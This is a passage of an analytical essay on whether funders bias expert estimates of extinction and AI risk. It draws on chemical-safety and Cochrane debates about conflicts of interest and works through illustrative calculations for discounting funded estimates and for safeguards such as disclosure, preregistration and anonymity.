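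The result would still need careful interpretation, because a grant pays for time to study a danger, and someone who has studied it for three years may have good reasons to be more worried, or less. To separate the effect of learning from that of loyalty to the funder, researchers would need two funders with opposite wishes who paid for the same work, as the two sides did in the forensic experiment. A foundation that fears AI and a company that wants to reassure its customers could pay into a common pool and use a lottery to decide whose name appeared on each grant. If the recipients then learned the same things but the two groups' estimates diverged, the funder's name would be the most likely cause.

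Applicants who lose the lottery may also adjust what they say in the hope that the foundation will fund them next time. Both groups would then shift together, and the study would underestimate the effect. Confidential answers would reduce this problem when measuring beliefs, but they wouldn't change what people publish. The researchers should therefore also compare each person's private probability with any estimate published under their name.

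The expert panel would be a cheaper place to start. Its organisers already question people repeatedly, so they could ask each member once a year who pays for their work and track the estimates of those whose funder changes. People choose when to change funders, often because their views have changed, so this would be weaker evidence than a lottery, but it would at least show whether the funder or the estimate changed first.

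## How to discount or protect a funded estimate

Until somebody runs a test like this, a reader may know who paid for an estimate without knowing whether the money affected it. One response is to ignore the funder and judge only the work. Chemical safety researchers have argued at length about this approach, because manufacturers pay for most of the tests that regulators use.

### Judging the work alone

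Conrad and Becker (2010), in *Enhancing Credibility of Chemical Safety Studies*, wrote that counting industry funding against a study would be "antithetical to science". Conrad had a law and policy practice in Washington, and Becker worked for the American Chemistry Council, the manufacturers' trade association. They combined five earlier lists into ten criteria that anyone could apply to a study, whoever funded it. A study gains credibility if, for example, its lead scientist disclosed the funding, had a legal right to publish without the sponsor's approval, and released the data. Concern about the funder is only a reason to check the study against criteria like these.

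In *Conrad and Becker's "10 Criteria" Fall Short of Addressing Conflicts of Interest*, Sutton, Woodruff and colleagues (2011) replied that nobody had shown that the criteria reduce funding bias. They also disputed the claim that experts were converging on the criteria. Industry had funded two of the five lists, one of which Conrad had helped to write, and the other three treated funding as a possible source of bias. Sutton and colleagues wanted regulators to keep industry studies but take the funder into account when weighing the evidence.

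Conrad and Becker (2011) replied in *Chemical Safety Studies* that somebody pays for every study, and that environmental groups and governments can influence results too. They accepted that researchers had documented funding bias in drug trials, but said nobody had studied it systematically across toxicology. The evidence on chemicals was indeed thin. Elliott (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Criteria for Research Credibility*, cites a comparison of studies of four industrial chemicals, in which 6 of 43 industry-funded studies found evidence of harm, against 71 of 118 others. The industry-funded studies were thus about 2.2 times as likely to find no evidence of harm (86% against 40%). But people already worried about these chemicals, so they can't represent the whole field.

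Elliott, a philosopher of science, has a better objection to the ten criteria: most are only indirectly connected to whether a study is right. A scientist with full control of her data can still misread it, and a registered study can be poorly designed. If an indirect connection disqualifies funding as a criterion, it disqualifies most of the others too, and they have less evidence behind them. Elliott agrees that examining the evidence itself would be best, but regulators rarely have time for that, and even expert reviewers miss things.

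He worries most when three conditions hold together: the findings are hard to establish or need a lot of interpretation, somebody has a strong incentive to distort them, and that person has the opportunity. He doesn't conclude that readers should suspect everything industry pays for. A company's research on its own batteries, for example, usually doesn't meet the second condition, because customers notice when a battery doesn't work.

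Extinction estimates meet the first condition about as fully as any estimate could. Whether they meet the second is doubtful when nobody knows which number the sponsor would prefer. Whether they meet the third depends on the sponsor, since a foundation whose grantees publish freely has less opportunity to influence the results than a company whose staff need permission to publish. Elliott thought that citizens' groups generally posed a smaller threat than industry, partly because they have less money. That is less reassuring in AI safety, where a single grantmaker expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

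### Funding as a risk of bias

Medical researchers had the same argument about Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool, a checklist that reviewers use to rate each trial as low, high or unclear risk on matters such as randomisation and missing data. Lisa Bero, who had compared the reviews of passive smoking, wanted to add the funding source as a standard item. She argued that the existing items didn't capture the differences between sponsored and other trials, and that her opponents were assuming reviewers could identify and measure every way bias can enter a trial.

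*Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (Sterne, 2013) argues that funding can bias a meta-analysis even when the individual trials, which the tool rates, are sound. If a company publishes its trials with favorable results and hides the others, a meta-analysis of the published trials will be biased because the others are missing. Sterne wanted reviewers to search harder for unpublished results, compare all the available treatments at once, and report conflicts of interest as context.

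His main example was Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. In a Merck-funded trial comparing it with an older drug, naproxen, patients on Vioxx had fewer ulcers but five times the risk of a heart attack (interval 1.7 to 14.5). The trial's authors suggested that naproxen protects the heart. Eleven of the 13 principal authors had financial ties to Merck, and the other two worked there. By the time Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, an estimated 80 million people had taken it.

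Sterne argued that the danger had been visible in the published results. A "high risk of bias" label would have led readers to distrust the figures that showed it. But the example also supports Bero's position, because knowing who paid gave readers a good reason to doubt the comforting explanation. An estimate of extinction risk is more like that explanation than like the count of heart attacks, so its funder matters more than the funder of a table of data would.

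While the dispute continued, reviewers treated funding in different ways. *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* (Lundh and Hróbjartsson, 2019) reported that about three in ten Cochrane reviews in a sample of 100 included commercial funding in the risk-of-bias tool, mostly under "other bias", even though the tool had no item for funding. It also contrasted two reviews of antidepressants. One rated every industry trial as at high risk of bias and the evidence as very low in quality. The other found no substantial differences by funder, though it had few non-industry trials to compare. Its ratings of the evidence varied, and were moderate for most comparisons involving certain drugs, such as escitalopram. The revised tool, described in *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)*, still has no item for funding and drops the "other bias" category.

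Reviewers now have a tool for assessing funding, called TACIT. Hróbjartsson's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* lists Bero and Sterne as members of the working group. In the version he presented, reviewers ask whether a funder or researcher with an important conflict of interest had an important role in the trial's design, its conduct, or its analysis and reporting. If so, they record "notable concern", a weaker verdict than bias. In *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, Lundh, Boutron and colleagues suggest that reviewers then compare the trials that raise concern with the rest, or check whether leaving out those that raise concern changes the answer. Cochrane's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* page invites reviewers to use an unpublished version and gives early 2026 as the planned date for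 submitting a paper on it.

This seems the right compromise, because it makes the funder a reason to run a comparison rather than a reason to mark a trial down. Hróbjartsson's version presumes that commercial funders have important conflicts but lets reviewers judge that some non-commercial funders don't. For catastrophic risk, the presumption would need to cover non-commercial funders too, because the largest donors in this field are non-commercial and have past decisions to defend.

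### Dividing the odds

A reader who wants to adjust a number has to decide how far the sponsor moved it. Suppose, with invented figures throughout, that a source's funding doubles the odds it reports. A reported 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Halving them gives 1 to 18, and

1 / (1 + 18) = 5.3%

If the sponsor wanted reassurance and halved the odds, the reader should double them instead.

| Reported | If the sponsor doubled the odds | If the sponsor halved the odds |
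|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 82% | 95% |

Doubling is near the top of the range that the allegiance experiments suggest. In the earlier example of two opposed sponsors, the largest forensic effect multiplies a sponsored expert's odds by about 1.9, and the debating effect by about 1.2. Dividing the odds by these factors lowers a 10% estimate to 5.5% or 8.5%.

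This method corrects for a shift in an expert's judgment. It is the wrong correction when funders have selected experts for views they already held, because that selection doesn't change anyone's estimate. A reader who suspects selection should leave the individual estimates unadjusted and find out what the unfunded experts think.

### Treating the estimate as testimony

The other method starts from the reader's own opinion and asks how much an expert's statement should change it. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain risk is high. A funded expert would call it high 90% of the time if it were high, and 60% of the time if it were low. An independent expert would do so 80% and 20% of the time. When an expert says "high", Bayes' rule multiplies the reader's odds by the ratio of that expert's two rates:

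Funded: (1/9) × (0.90 / 0.60) = 1/6, a probability of 14%

Independent: (1/9) × (0.80 / 0.20) = 4/9, a probability of 31%

The funded expert is actually better at catching real dangers. Her warning carries less weight because she would probably have given it anyway.

If the funded expert instead says "low", the ratio is 0.10 / 0.40 = 1/4, the same as for the independent expert (0.20 / 0.80). Either statement lowers the reader's estimate from 10% to 2.7%. With these rates, a statement against the sponsor's interest deserves full weight, so a reader who discounts everything a funded expert says ignores good evidence. The same holds for a company scientist who gives a high estimate when the company wanted a low one.

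Agreement among funded experts is harder to weigh. Ten of them saying "high" would take the reader from 10% to 86% if their mistakes were independent, because

(1/9) × 1.5¹⁰ = 6.4

and odds of 6.4 to 1 are 86%. If all ten lean the same way for the same reason and always make the same mistakes, the tenth statement adds nothing to the first and the answer stays at 14%. A shared funder is one thing that could make their mistakes match. So is a shared training or circle of friends.

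### The size of the discount

Both methods need a number that nobody has measured. Measuring how often a funded expert raises false alarms about extinction would require comparing her warnings with many known outcomes. Assuming a false-alarm rate of 60% gives an answer of 14%, while assuming 45% gives 18% and assuming 80% gives 11%. A reader who already dislikes an estimate can easily choose a discount large enough to dismiss it, which replaces the sponsor's bias with the reader's.

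Drug research supplies figures for the funding effect, but they measure how companies' trials differ from other trials, not how far a grant moves a forecaster. The direction of the bias can also be uncertain. If a reader thinks a sponsor is equally likely to have doubled or halved the odds behind a reported 10%, the corrected figure is either 5.3% or 18%, and the average of the two is 12%. It is then sensible to keep the estimate roughly where it was but trust it less.

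A reader who corrects for funding has to correct for sponsors on both sides. Suppose a grantee of a foundation worried about a catastrophe puts its probability at 10%, a scientist at a company that wants reassurance puts it at 1%, and the reader thinks each sponsor changed the odds by a factor of two in the direction it favored. Correcting both estimates gives 5.3% and 2.0%, and their midpoint in log-odds stays at 3.2%. Correcting only the grantee's estimate lowers the midpoint to 2.3%, and correcting only the scientist's raises it to 4.5%, so a one-sided correction favors the sponsor whose estimate is left alone. The reader can fairly use unequal factors if there is evidence that one sponsor had more control, but should be able to state that evidence.

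Neither discount is appropriate for reasoning that the reader can check. Anyone who doubts Fouchier's 100-fold reduction for quarantine can substitute a smaller one and recalculate, without guessing how his funding affected his estimate. Conrad and Becker's advice is right in such cases, but it fails when an expert gives only a number, because the reader has no reasoning to check.

### Disclosure

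Since discounting involves so much guesswork, preventing the influence would be better. A sponsor can influence who receives funding, what they study, how they do the work, and what they publish. Disclosure, the most common protection, helps readers know where to look for bias but doesn't block any of these. Krimsky thought that on its own it only replaces "secrecy of bias" with "openness of bias".

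Disclosure can also backfire. Elliott cites psychological research by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore which suggests that people who have disclosed a conflict may feel more comfortable about being biased, and that those who hear the disclosure struggle to judge how much to discount. As an invented example, suppose an honest estimate would be 5%. An adviser who hides her conflict multiplies the odds by 1.5 and reports 7.3%. If she discloses it, she feels free to multiply the odds by 3 and reports 13.6%. A reader who then divides the odds by 1.5 gets 9.5%, which is further from the honest estimate than the 7.3% she would have reported without disclosing. The research concerns advice in general rather than forecasts of catastrophe, so it shows only a possible danger, but one that disclosure rules should allow for. Disclosure is still needed, because without it readers couldn't discount at all and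 nobody could study the funding effect.

Disclosures can also get lost when reviews summarise trials. In a sample of 151 Cochrane reviews published by 2012, only 46 reported who had funded the trials they covered, and 16 reported the trial authors' conflicts of interest. Many social media researchers did not disclose their ties at all. Earlier disclosure may help. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which covers trial protocols, treats disclosure as a way to plan around a conflict before the work starts. The organisers of an expert panel could likewise ask about funding when they choose its members, while they can still balance the panel.

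### Several funders

Spreading the money among funders changes who receives it and makes each researcher less dependent on any one sponsor. It works only if the funders want different things. In the invented profession whose median estimate is 5%, a funder who backed the most worried fifth raised the public average to 30%. Adding five more donors who shared that funder's worry would leave the average at 30%. A second funder who gave the same amount to the least worried fifth would bring it back to 5%. If the first funder supported four times as many people as the second, the average would be 16%.

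The drug and sweetener studies show that sponsors with opposing interests tend to get opposing findings, which at least lets readers see the disagreement. Elliott also points to cases where industry and other interested parties jointly designed and paid for studies that many people trusted. That trust is useful, but it isn't evidence that the studies were more accurate.

A stronger safeguard separates the sponsor from the researcher. Elliott suggests that chemical companies should pay for safety tests while a government agency designs them and picks the laboratories, so that the laboratories would keep getting contracts whatever they found. Conrad and Becker had rejected third-party funding as too costly and complicated for routine use, given some 15,000 chemicals on the American market. That objection has little force for catastrophic risk, because there are only a handful of major surveys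 and forecasting tournaments, and a common pool to fund them would be cheap. However, people who wanted influence would target the agency or board in charge of the pool, as Elliott concedes about his own proposal.

### Committing to publish

The last route for bias is the sponsor's choice of which results to release, and a commitment to publish, made before anyone knows the result, blocks it. Of these protections, this one has the best evidence. Oostrom found almost no sponsorship effect in preregistered psychiatric drug trials, though few of the trials in her sample were preregistered.

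Conrad and Becker's criteria give the scientist a right to publish. Two of the lists they drew on went further. One included a duty to publish, and the other an obligation to try to publish within a set time. A right protects a researcher from a sponsor who wants to bury a finding, but it doesn't help when the researcher would also rather bury it, perhaps because the next grant application is due. For forecasts, a foundation could announce the questions, the list of experts and the publication date before it collects any answers. This method suits surveys and tournaments better than individual essays, because a lone analyst could still work out an estimate in private and then register only a question whose answer she already likes.

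### Anonymous answers

Experts have less reason to shade their answers if the funder can't learn who said what. Anonymity therefore also protects against the last route by which funding can affect an estimate, a person's decision about what to say. Cremer and Kemp's account of scholars who were afraid to offend donors suggests that this pressure exists, but no experiment has shown that anonymity changes estimates of extinction. It would be easy to test this by randomly assigning half of a panel to answer anonymously and half under their names, then comparing their estimates.

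Anonymity doesn't help if funding has already changed what an expert believes. The debaters stood to earn money for accurate answers, and their answers still moved towards the side they had to argue. Anonymity doesn't correct for selection either, because a funder who has picked worried experts will still get high estimates of risk from them. It also hides the funding information readers need to discount an estimate, unless the organisers publish the results grouped by type of funder. In a field with a few dozen specialists, even grouped results might reveal who gave an unusual answer.

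### Joint work by opponents

Opponents can agree on a question, a method and what would count as evidence for each side before they begin. Neither sponsor can then easily control the question or the method. Fouchier and his critics had no such agreement, and their estimates differed by a factor of tens of millions.

Opponents probably won't agree on a number. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters and experts debated for months and still differed by a factor of 100 on engineered pathogens. TACIT is a modest but more encouraging example. Bero and Sterne had publicly disagreed about whether funding is a source of bias, but both joined the group that produced TACIT, a procedure people can use without settling that question. Opponents who study extinction might manage something similar, such as a list of the steps where their estimates differ.

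### Scoring nearer questions

Forecasters can also answer questions that will resolve soon, so their scores reveal any habitual slant. Scoring affects how they forecast and gives funders a reason to choose people with good records. It can also show that forecasters with a financial stake are accurate. In Todd's comparison, company leaders with an obvious stake had forecast AI progress better than most.

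Detecting a forecaster's slant takes far fewer questions about events with middling probabilities than about rare events. Suppose a forecaster doubles the odds on everything. For events that actually happen 20% of the time, she says 33%, and about 90 resolved questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the error. For events that happen 1% of the time, she says 2%, and the same chance of detection would take about 1,300 questions. A scoring programme therefore needs many questions about ordinary events, such as laboratory infections or failed safety tests, and few about rare disasters.

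The evidence suggests that scoring does little to deter bias. Credit rating agencies inflated ratings even though they knew that defaults would eventually expose their mistakes. A tenfold increase in the prize for accuracy did not clearly reduce debaters' bias. Scores are more useful for helping readers decide whom to believe, but a forecaster with an excellent record of predicting events a year ahead may have no special insight into extinction.

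### Decisions that need no exact number

Elliott's most unusual suggestion is to make the decision depend less on the disputed finding. For example, a 1989 Massachusetts law lists suspicious chemicals and requires companies that use large amounts to explain why they need them and whether they have alternatives. Regulators don't have to win an argument about exactly how toxic each chemical is, so companies gain less by prolonging it.

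Some precautions against catastrophe could work this way. If a safeguard is worth its cost whenever the risk exceeds 0.1%, a government doesn't need to choose between estimates of 0.4% and 25%, and a sponsor gains little by shifting either one. This won't work for expensive measures. A long halt to AI development might be worthwhile at 25% but not at 0.4%, so the estimate, and who influenced it, would matter a great deal.
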